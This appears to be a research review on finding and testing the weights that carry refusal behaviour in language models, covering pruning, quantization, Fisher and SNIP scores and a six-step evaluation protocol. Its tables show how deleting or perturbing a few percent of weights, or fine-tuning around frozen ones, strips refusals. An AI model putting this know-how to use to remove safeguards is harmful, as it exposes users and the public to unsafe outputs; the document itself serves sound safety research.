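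With 30% of the channels pruned, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 57% of prompts from WildJailbreak, compared with 38% under Probe Pruning and 32% under random pruning. The relative improvement over Probe Pruning was smaller in Qwen2.5-14B (37%) and Gemma-3-12B (13%).

A higher refusal rate could just mean that the model refuses more of everything. Patel and colleagues also measured how often the pruned model made the same decision as the unpruned one. In Llama 2, agreement rose from 62% to 74%, so the additional refusals were mostly appropriate by that standard. The paper's text gives 57.5% for Probe Pruning, which doesn't match its table. The published condition for the check also has its sign reversed, so as printed it would protect the channels when a batch looks harmless.

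AAPP protects channels that are active on harmful prompts, but a channel can be active because it represents the subject, the writing style or the disguise of a jailbreak. Protecting the same number of channels chosen at random, or by their activity on harmless prompts, would show whether it matters which channels are protected.

### Fisher scores for quantization

Quantization rounds weights to fewer bits instead of deleting them. The pruning formula still applies, with the rounding error in place of the whole weight. *FAMPWQ* (2026), which gives more bits to sensitive layers, supports using the Fisher this way for utility. It reports a correlation of 0.91 between the Fisher scores of LLaMA-7B's layers and the measured rise in perplexity from quantizing each layer. At an average of 3.5 bits, perplexity rose by 0.42 when bits were assigned by Fisher scores, 0.85 when assigned by weight magnitudes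 and 1.19 when assigned at random.

*Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (2025) compared predicted and actual changes in loss when it quantized Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits, and found the quadratic estimate "very inaccurate". This is compatible with the *FAMPWQ* result, because *FAMPWQ* needs only the relative sensitivity of layers.

The closest test of Fisher scores on safety comes from Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*. They compute each weight's mean squared gradient on 128 examples and define

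safety score = (value on harmful requests) − β × (value on ordinary instructions)

They add a similar score for fairness, keep the highest-ranked weights at 16 bits and quantize the rest to 4 bits with AWQ, a common method. Their main setting keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits, which averages 11.2 bits per weight and gives up much of the compression. The table compares their score with SNIP on Llama 3.1 8B. The unquantized model had ASRs of 6.1% on Do-Not-Answer and 9.7% on HEx-PHI, and the model quantized with plain AWQ had 6.0% and 9.0%.

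| Weights kept at 16 bits | Do-Not-Answer, Fisher (%) | Do-Not-Answer, SNIP (%) | HEx-PHI, Fisher (%) | HEx-PHI, SNIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.3 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

SNIP did better on one benchmark and the Fisher score on the other, so there is no clear winner. The largest gap on HEx-PHI is eight replies out of 300. The Fisher score also includes terms for fairness and ordinary instructions, which makes the comparison less direct.

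Protecting weights also can't explain the largest gains. The unquantized model gave safe replies to 15.2% of harmful requests in Korean, the plain AWQ model to 9.6%, and the protected model to 66.1%. Keeping weights at their original precision should bring a quantized model closer to the original's behaviour, but the protected model replied safely more than four times as often as the original. Something else must have changed. The model may have become more likely to refuse requests in general, but Al Hakim and colleagues didn't measure this. The main experiments also have no control that keeps random weights at 16 bits.

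*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses SNIP to choose which weights to repair after quantization. The repair trains the quantized model to prefer the original model's replies to its own. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, repairing all the weights reduced the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.6%. Repairing the top 60% gave 1.8%, and the top 20% gave 13.9%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that identifying safety-critical weights matters, but the 42.2% is for a model with no repair, and they didn't try repairing a random 60%.

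Other methods don't use importance scores. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts the quantization so that activations on harmful and harmless requests stay separate. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds an alignment term to the quantization objective and needs only standard calibration data.

### Checking a pruned model

A developer should run four checks on the model before and after pruning, with the same prompts and settings:

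1. **Refusals of harmful requests.** Include jailbreaks, because ordinary prompts can miss the damage. Pruning Llama 2 with general instructions raised its ASR by one point on plain prompts and by 15 points with suffixes. Read a sample of replies too. *UniComp* (2026) gives an example of an automatic judge labelling a safe refusal as harmful in a test that asked for replies in "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking characters.

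2. **Refusals of harmless requests.** Report this rate separately. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, deleted whole layers from four small models and then fine-tuned them. Before pruning, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and one kind of fine-tuning, it refused 50% and 6%. A score that averages correct decisions on both kinds of prompt barely changed, from 73% to 72%, although the model now answered half of the unsafe prompts.

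3. **Coherence.** Sort replies to harmful requests into refusals, harmful answers and nonsense. A broken model can get almost any ASR, depending on the judge. When Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Gemma-7B with a method that didn't suit it, the model produced only invalid or irrelevant replies, yet two safety classifiers gave it an ASR of 100%. A toxicity score can mislead in the other direction, since Patel and colleagues warn that heavily pruned models may seem less toxic because their text is less coherent.

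4. **Utility.** Test several abilities, including ones that require long or exact answers. In the four models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned, accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions stayed at 57% to 87% of its original level, while mathematics and function calling (writing correct commands for other software) fell to 7% or less. Perplexity isn't enough either, because Wee and colleagues found that quantized models could keep low perplexity while losing much of their safety.

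## Testing whether the selected parameters carry aligned behaviour

Each of these methods ranks weights or directions, but the ranking is only a hypothesis about which ones carry aligned behaviour. The top-ranked weights may produce refusals, or they may produce fluent English, which a model also needs to refuse. They may also reflect the particular harmful prompts the researchers used. Researchers can test a ranking in four ways but rarely apply all four to the same one.

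### Four tests

| Test | Procedure | What success shows | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the selected weights and measure the attack success rate (ASR) | Refusals depend on these weights | Random weights from the same layers, changed by the same total amount |
| Utility | Measure ordinary abilities after the same change | The weights matter more for refusals than for other abilities | Weights selected on ordinary prompts, which should show the opposite pattern |
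| Stability | Repeat the selection with other harmful prompts | The selection reflects the model and not just the prompts | The overlap expected by chance |
| Protection | Hold the weights fixed during fine-tuning | Fine-tuning damages refusals through these weights | Equally many other weights held fixed, with the new task learned equally well |

The size of the change matters because many importance scores favour large weights. SNIP and Wanda, for example, both use the size of the weight as a factor in the score. If the selected weights are three times as large as random ones, deleting them changes the model nine times as much, measured by squared distance. The model might then stop refusing just because the change was larger. Choosing random weights of similar size for the comparison removes this difference.

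A selection can pass the intervention test and still fail the protection test. Even if disabling the selected parameters removes aligned behaviour, protecting them won't preserve it when changes to other parameters can remove it too.

### Deleting a few percent of the weights

Most of this research starts from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). Wei, Huang and colleagues scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models with SNIP, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They selected the weights that ranked high for safety but not for utility. Deleting these weights, less than 3% of the total in the 7B model, raised the attack success rate from near zero to almost 100%. Average accuracy on six reasoning and reading tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally.

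Subtracting the utility weights was essential. When Wei and colleagues skipped this step and deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, the model stopped refusing, but its accuracy on the six tests fell to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, so the model had lost nearly all the ability they measure. Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so even gibberish would count, and the weights passed the intervention test only because deleting them had broken the model.

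Even an accuracy of 0.5 is a fairly lenient threshold, since a model can lose almost 40% of its above-chance score and still meet it. A second experiment, in which they removed directions from each weight matrix instead of single weights, provides stronger evidence. In one case, removing a small share of the directions raised the ASR to 71% on plain prompts and left accuracy at 0.58.

They also trained simple classifiers on the activity of single attention heads to tell harmful from harmless requests. For more than half of the heads, the classifier was over 95% accurate. Yet at the same utility, deleting the most predictive heads affected safety less than deleting the weights found by subtraction. A part of the model can therefore carry information about harm without causing the model to refuse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage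 Relocates*, where three base models with no safety training separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as their aligned versions.

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) ran a similar test on whole neurons and input channels. They scored each unit without gradients, multiplying how much its activity varies across prompts by the squared size of its outgoing weights. They sorted the units into groups by comparing their scores on harmful and ordinary prompts, then deleted one group at a time. The table gives the ASR without a system prompt.

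| Model | Units deleted | Share of all units | ASR | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | – | 18% | 58.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mainly for safety | 1.3% | 84% | 56.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mainly for utility | 13.3% | 48% | 42.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Redundant | 14.8% | 19% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | – | 29% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Mainly for safety | 1.4% | 93% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Mainly for utility | 6.8% | 24% | 44.4% |
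| Llama 3 8B | Redundant | 6.6% | 24% | 60.8% |

In Llama 3, the safety and utility groups show opposite patterns, as they should if the selection is specific. In Llama 2, the separation is only partial because deleting the utility units also raised the attack success rate by 30 points. The redundant units are a weaker control than random ones because Li and Kim chose them for having little effect. Li and Kim also set the size of each group based on the resulting damage, so part of the contrast may come from the chosen sizes.

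Both studies find that a small share of the weights matters far more for refusals than its size would suggest, but neither finds that the rest of the model is irrelevant to safety. Li and Kim classify about 71% of Llama 2's units as serving both safety and utility.

### Scoring weights by a judge's verdict

SNIP measures how much a weight affects the probability of a recorded refusal. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, measure its effect on a safety judge's verdict instead. The model answers harmful prompts, and Llama-Guard-3-8B gives the probability that each answer is safe. If S is the average of these probabilities, the expected safety impact (ESI) of weight i is

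ESI_i = | σ_i × ∂S/∂θ_i |

where σ_i is a standard deviation that stands for how far the weight is likely to move. It presumably describes the spread of values in the weight's matrix, since a finished model contains only one value for each weight. Tokens are discrete, so the verdict has no gradient with respect to the weights. Qi and colleagues get around this by feeding the judge smooth mixtures of tokens.

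The two-reply model, which refuses 99 times in 100, suggests why this could work better. If the judge scores every refusal 1 and every compliant reply 0, S is the probability of refusal. Its gradient is 0.0099 for the refusal logit and zero for the logit that chooses between "I cannot" and "I can't". With recorded refusals, the gradients have sizes of 0.01 and 0.5, so SNIP would score the wording 50 times higher than the refusal if the weights were equally large. Using the judge's score doesn't increase the gradient for a confident refusal, but it gives a gradient of zero to weights that affect only the wording.

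To test the ranking, they used prompts from AdvBench to select the top 1% of weights and added random noise to them. They then measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, with GPT-4o judging the replies.

| Weights changed | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 16.2% | 13.0% | 3.2% |
| Random | 15.6% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 3.5% |
| Gradient size alone | 32.4% | 37.5% | 17.4% | 5.8% |
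| Wanda | 36.8% | 40.0% | 18.1% | 7.5% |
| SNIP | 37.6% | 42.8% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| ESI | 59.1% | 56.3% | 37.1% | 24.2% |

ESI did best in all four models, and random noise had almost no effect. The ranking also held on WildJailbreak, and using a different judge for selection hardly changed the results.

Qi and colleagues didn't measure utility after adding the noise. But their ASR counts only replies that fully carry out the request, so a model producing nonsense would score low. The changed models must therefore have still been able to write harmful answers that the judge considered complete, though they could have become worse at other tasks.

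A more serious gap is that their description of the test doesn't give the scale of the noise, so the size of the change is unknown. ESI favours weights from matrices with a large spread. If the noise is proportional to that spread, it changes ESI's selection more than the others.

The formula behind ESI doesn't fully explain the result either. It is a linear approximation, and random noise is as likely to push a weight up as down, so to first order the noise should improve safety as often as it harms it. Yet the ASR rose in every model, which means most of the effect must come from higher-order terms that the score leaves out. ESI may find sensitive weights for a slightly different reason from the one that motivates it.

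They also tried the opposite intervention. Training only the top 1% of weights on 800 safe examples reduced the ASR of the base Llama 3 8B from 41.2% to 7.4%, compared with 34.8% after training a random 1% and 5.9% after training all the weights. But training weights with large gradients may work better for any task, as it did for mathematics in Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng's experiments. Training the top 1% selected on ordinary prompts would show whether ESI's weights are especially good at learning refusals.

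### Ten data sets and ten selections

A selection that passes the first two tests could still depend on the prompts used to find it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, argue that a real safety region should meet three criteria: changing it changes safety, changing it leaves other abilities alone, and different safety data identify the same region. They tested the third criterion, which earlier studies had mostly skipped.

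For each method they made ten selections, one using the data set from the method's original paper and nine using new samples from a large collection of harmful questions. For SNIP and Wanda, each set contained 128 examples. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights common to all ten selections divided by the number in at least one. They then removed the weights that the same method selects on ordinary instructions and measured the IoU again. The ranges cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several selection sizes.

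| Method | What it selects | IoU | IoU without utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

A fifth method, SafeLayer, selects consecutive layers. Tests on all ten data sets confirmed that the middle layers begin to treat harmful and harmless prompts differently. But the tests failed to reproduce the published boundaries of the safety layers, and the boundaries moved when the test prompts changed.

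These overlaps are far above chance, even with the utility weights removed, though Li, Su and colleagues call them low to moderate. Two random selections of 1% share 0.01% of all weights and together cover 1.99%, which gives an IoU of 0.005. For ten random selections, the IoU is about 10⁻¹⁹.

A ten-way IoU is also a strict measure, because a weight that nine selections contain and one misses counts as a disagreement. Suppose each selection consists of a core that all ten share, making up a fraction c of it, and a remainder found in no other selection. The IoU is then

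c / (10 − 9c)

With c = 0.8, the IoU is 0.29, the value for SNIP's top 1% in Llama 2 7B. A seemingly low IoU can therefore occur when ten selections share 80% of their weights. This shared core could be smaller if some of the other weights appear in several selections. Even then, at an IoU of 0.29, pairs of selections must share at least two thirds of their weights on average.

The same example helps to explain the drop after removing utility weights. Suppose each selection has 100 weights, 80 in the core and 20 of its own, for a total of 280 distinct weights across the selections. If 36 of the core weights also rank high for ordinary instructions, removing them leaves 44 shared weights out of 244, an IoU of 0.18. Li, Su and colleagues found the same IoU when they removed the top 2% of utility weights from the top 1% of safety weights. In this example, nearly half of the weights selected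 with every safety data set also serve ordinary replies. Wei and colleagues saw the same entanglement between the top 5% of weights for safety and the top 5% for utility, which overlapped strongly in some layers, and more in attention than in the multilayer perceptrons.

High stability alone doesn't show that a method has found the parameters responsible for safety. Ranking weights by size ignores the prompts, so it would select the same weights every time and get an IoU of 1. This may partly explain Wanda's greater stability, since its score includes weight size but no gradient.

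Much of the instability comes from changing the source of the prompts. When Li, Su and colleagues applied SafeNeuron to Llama 3 8B and added the data sets one at a time, the last of the nine similar samples lowered the utility-free IoU by only 3.3%. When they added the original paper's data set last, the IoU fell by 23.7%. A researcher who resamples one benchmark to check stability would therefore overestimate how stable the selection is.

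*NeST* (2026) seems to contradict these results, but the disagreement is partly due to how the studies measure overlap. It trains classifiers on activations to find safety neurons and reports an average overlap of 76.8% between runs with different random seeds, as well as high overlap between harmful data sets. If the 76.8% compares runs in pairs, two selections share about 87% of their neurons, and by the formula above ten such selections would have an IoU of only 0.40. The seed test also changes only the training of the classifier, so it measures the noise in the method, not the effect of different prompts.

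### Directions instead of single weights

A behaviour could depend on a stable combination of weights even if no individual weight is especially important. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the change in each weight matrix. They did the same for models they had fine-tuned only on safe replies, so that the directions would reflect safety and not general chat training.

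Next they fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful replies, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the top alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should keep more of its effect than the mathematical update. As controls, they used directions chosen at random from the same decomposition and directions from a random matrix. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

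The table shows harmfulness after they kept three quarters of the directions.

| Directions kept | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the aligned model) | 1.55 | 2.80 |
| Top alignment directions | 1.90 | 3.66 |
| Random alignment directions | 1.92 | 3.55 |
| Directions from a random matrix | 1.83 | 3.56 |
| All (the full update) | 2.09 | 4.07 |

The top directions had a slightly stronger effect than random ones in Llama and made no clear difference in Qwen. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the top directions also increased the benefit of the mathematics training, and concluded that these directions have a large effect on behaviour in general and no special connection to safety.

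They also fine-tuned on data in which 20% of the examples were harmful, then tried to clean the update by removing the top alignment directions from it. This reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced mathematical ability faster. In another comparison, harmful updates and safety updates never overlapped more than other pairs of updates did. The overlap measure ignores sign, so it would have been high if harmful training simply reversed the changes from safety training.

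These results are evidence against a common way of finding safety directions, but they don't rule out directions found with the Fisher. The singular vectors show where alignment moved the weights furthest, whereas the Fisher's eigenvectors show where a small move changes the replies most. SafeAnchor's success in blocking such eigenvectors doesn't show that they are specific to safety, because moving the weights along them may change the model's behaviour in general.

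### Holding the selected weights fixed

The protection test is the most useful in practice, and its results conflict. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores in Llama 2 7B and fine-tuned the rest on everyday instructions from Alpaca.

| Weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
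| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the model helped after fine-tuning on 10 examples but made almost no difference after 100. The small benefit could also come from having fewer weights to train, since no run froze random weights for comparison. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

A simple change in other weights may be enough to offset a frozen one. If a frozen weight contributes 4.6 to the refusal logit, other weights can contribute −4.6, and the model then answers half of harmful requests even though the frozen weight hasn't changed. Guo and colleagues saw something similar when they decoded a model's internal states layer by layer. After harmless fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier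 and ended higher.

Li and Kim report more success. They froze the safety units and the most important 6% of the units that serve both functions, then fine-tuned on Dolly, another set of everyday instructions. Llama 2's ASR on HEx-PHI rose from 2.4% to 15.0%, compared with 25.0% when they froze nothing. Llama 3's ASR reached 51.8% instead of 60.0%, although they also froze the first 12 of its 32 layers. They trained the frozen models for twice as many epochs, so weaker learning doesn't explain the difference. But they too didn't test freezing randomly chosen units, and the models still lost much of their safety.

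The two studies' results probably differ more because of the fine-tuning than because of the selected weights. Both studies used Llama 2 7B and counted refusals by keywords. With nothing frozen, training on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate on AdvBench to 94% in one study, while Alpaca training raised it to only 5.3% in the other. Kim and colleagues had already found that better training settings prevent much of the damage. Freezing may help only when the fine-tuning is mild.

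The best-controlled positive result comes from Qi and colleagues, who trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI scores and compared this with training a random 10%. On school mathematics, Llama 3 8B improved from 71.1% to 78.0% with the low-scoring weights and to 77.8% with the random ones. Training the low-scoring weights raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 15.0% to 15.6%, while training the random ones raised it to 26.1%. Results were similar for two other models and two other tasks. ESI therefore helps to choose weights that are safe to train, at least when the training data is harmless.

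That claim is weaker than the one in the paper's title. The method froze 90% of the model, so the experiment doesn't show that protecting the top 1% would be enough. The rise on WildJailbreak also reached 2.0 points, twice the 1% limit in the abstract.

Lee and colleagues ran a much harder test on six chat models, using 100 harmful examples. To find the depth at which refusals could be recovered, they replaced the damaged model's internal state with the original model's at each layer in turn and checked whether it refused again. They then froze every layer up to that depth, repeated the fine-tuning, and compared the result with freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model.

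Refusal rates stayed between 0% and 3% in all six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the depth at which refusals recovered moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28, above the frozen part, so the damage had moved to layers that training could still change. Lee and colleagues also froze the layers that SafeLayer's original paper recommends, which worked no better than freezing other layers.

Freezing the selected layers did make more replies safe, however. In OLMo 2 13B, Llama Guard labelled 23% to 63% of replies unsafe when these layers were frozen, compared with 89% to 96% when the control layers were frozen instead. Across the six models, many of the additional safe replies contained a legal or ethical warning instead of a refusal. Freezing could also preserve refusals when less of the training data was harmful. When 5 of the 100 training examples were harmful, Llama 3.1 refused 74% to 92% of harmful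 requests and still learned its new task. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing could therefore help a company whose customers' data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but it won't stop someone who deliberately includes more.

### How much the unstable selections matter

Defenders of safety regions can argue that different weights can serve the same function, so low overlap between two selections wouldn't make either one wrong. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) relies on this flexibility. It disables the neurons that contribute most to refusals and trains the rest of the network to refuse without them. The argument is plausible, and the way the damage moved in Lee and colleagues' experiments supports it. But it weakens the case for protecting the selected weights, because a model that can rebuild refusals in other weights can probably learn to bypass them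 through other weights too.

Refusing a question about drugs and refusing one about hacking may also depend on partly different weights. Li, Su and colleagues tested this with data sets that each covered one type of harm. For SNIP and Wanda, similar subjects led to similar selections, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda figures are based on ten pairs of subjects, and some could be due to chance. Differences in subject can't be the whole explanation, since selections also disagreed when every data set mixed several types of harm. If they are part of it, a developer should build the calibration set from many types of harm and not expect one small sample to find every relevant weight.

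A third possibility is that the data sets agree on a direction but not on its largest entries. For example, two noisy estimates of a direction that changes 10,000 weights by the same amount could have a cosine of 0.9. Noise alone would determine which entries rank in the top 1% of each estimate, so the two selections would have an IoU of about 0.005. Comparing the selected weights would therefore miss the agreement in direction. Ponkshe and colleagues compared directions and found nothing specific to safety, but they looked only at the directions of large weight changes.

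Li, Su and colleagues didn't test whether their different selections have the same effect on refusals, and they list this as future work. It would be the most useful next experiment, because if weights selected with one data set also control refusals on another, which exact weights are selected matters little.

### Tests of the Fisher itself

Most of this evidence concerns SNIP, Wanda and other relatives of the diagonal Fisher, so it can't settle how well the Fisher itself works.

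The closest test is the gradient-size row in Qi and colleagues' comparison. The published formula takes the absolute value of the gradient over the whole data set. This ranks weights in the same order as an empirical Fisher that squares the gradient after averaging, because squaring preserves the order of positive numbers. That crude Fisher found weights that mattered much more than random ones, but it did slightly worse than SNIP and Wanda and much worse than ESI. A Fisher that squares each example's gradient before averaging might do better.

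The experiments with IRR and with quantization used a diagonal Fisher, but neither showed how much the Fisher contributed. Guo and colleagues measured a Fisher for whole blocks of weights but didn't alter the weights with high Fisher values.

No published study seems to have selected weights for refusals with K-FAC, or with a Fisher from the model's own sampled replies, and then applied all four tests. Better estimates might help, but even an exact Fisher would give high scores to weights that affect a refusal's wording, so using the judge's verdict may matter more.

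### A protocol for a new claim

Someone who reads that a method has found a model's safety weights could check the claim in six steps.

1. **Fix the method in advance.** Write down the score, the prompts and replies it uses, and the share of weights it selects. Use separate prompts for selecting weights, choosing settings and running the final test, and take the final test from a different source.

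2. **Make the comparison selections.** Draw at least 20 random selections with the same number of weights from each matrix and a similar distribution of weight sizes. Add one selection by weight size alone and one by the same score on ordinary prompts. For a claim about the Fisher, compare recorded refusals with replies sampled from the model. If the claimed selection beats all 20 random ones, the probability of that happening by luck is about 1 in 21.

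3. **Intervene by repairing a model.** Start with a model that has lost its refusals through fine-tuning, reset the selected weights to their aligned values, and measure how many refusals return. This tests the selection without making any model less safe. Compare selections that undo the same total squared change as well as selections with the same number of weights. If the fine-tuning hardly moved the selected weights, a failure here means only that the damage lies elsewhere.

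4. **Measure more than the ASR.** Run the same four checks as for a pruned model, and report test scores relative to guessing. An ASR near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 prompts and 2.5 with 400, so small differences need large test sets.

5. **Change the data.** Repeat the selection with harmful prompts from at least three sources, and report the overlap of each pair next to the overlap expected by chance. For K-FAC, compare the spaces that the leading directions span. Ponkshe and colleagues give a formula by which two random sets of 100 directions in 4,096 dimensions overlap by about 0.024. Then test whether the weights selected with one source restore refusals on prompts from another.

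6. **Protect the weights during fine-tuning.** Use harmless data first, then data with a few harmful examples of the kind that might slip in by accident. Compare the selection with the same number of frozen weights elsewhere, stop every run at the same loss on the new task, and record how far the remaining weights moved. If the selection restores refusals in step 3 but protects no better than its controls here, it is useful for repairing a model but not for keeping it safe during training.
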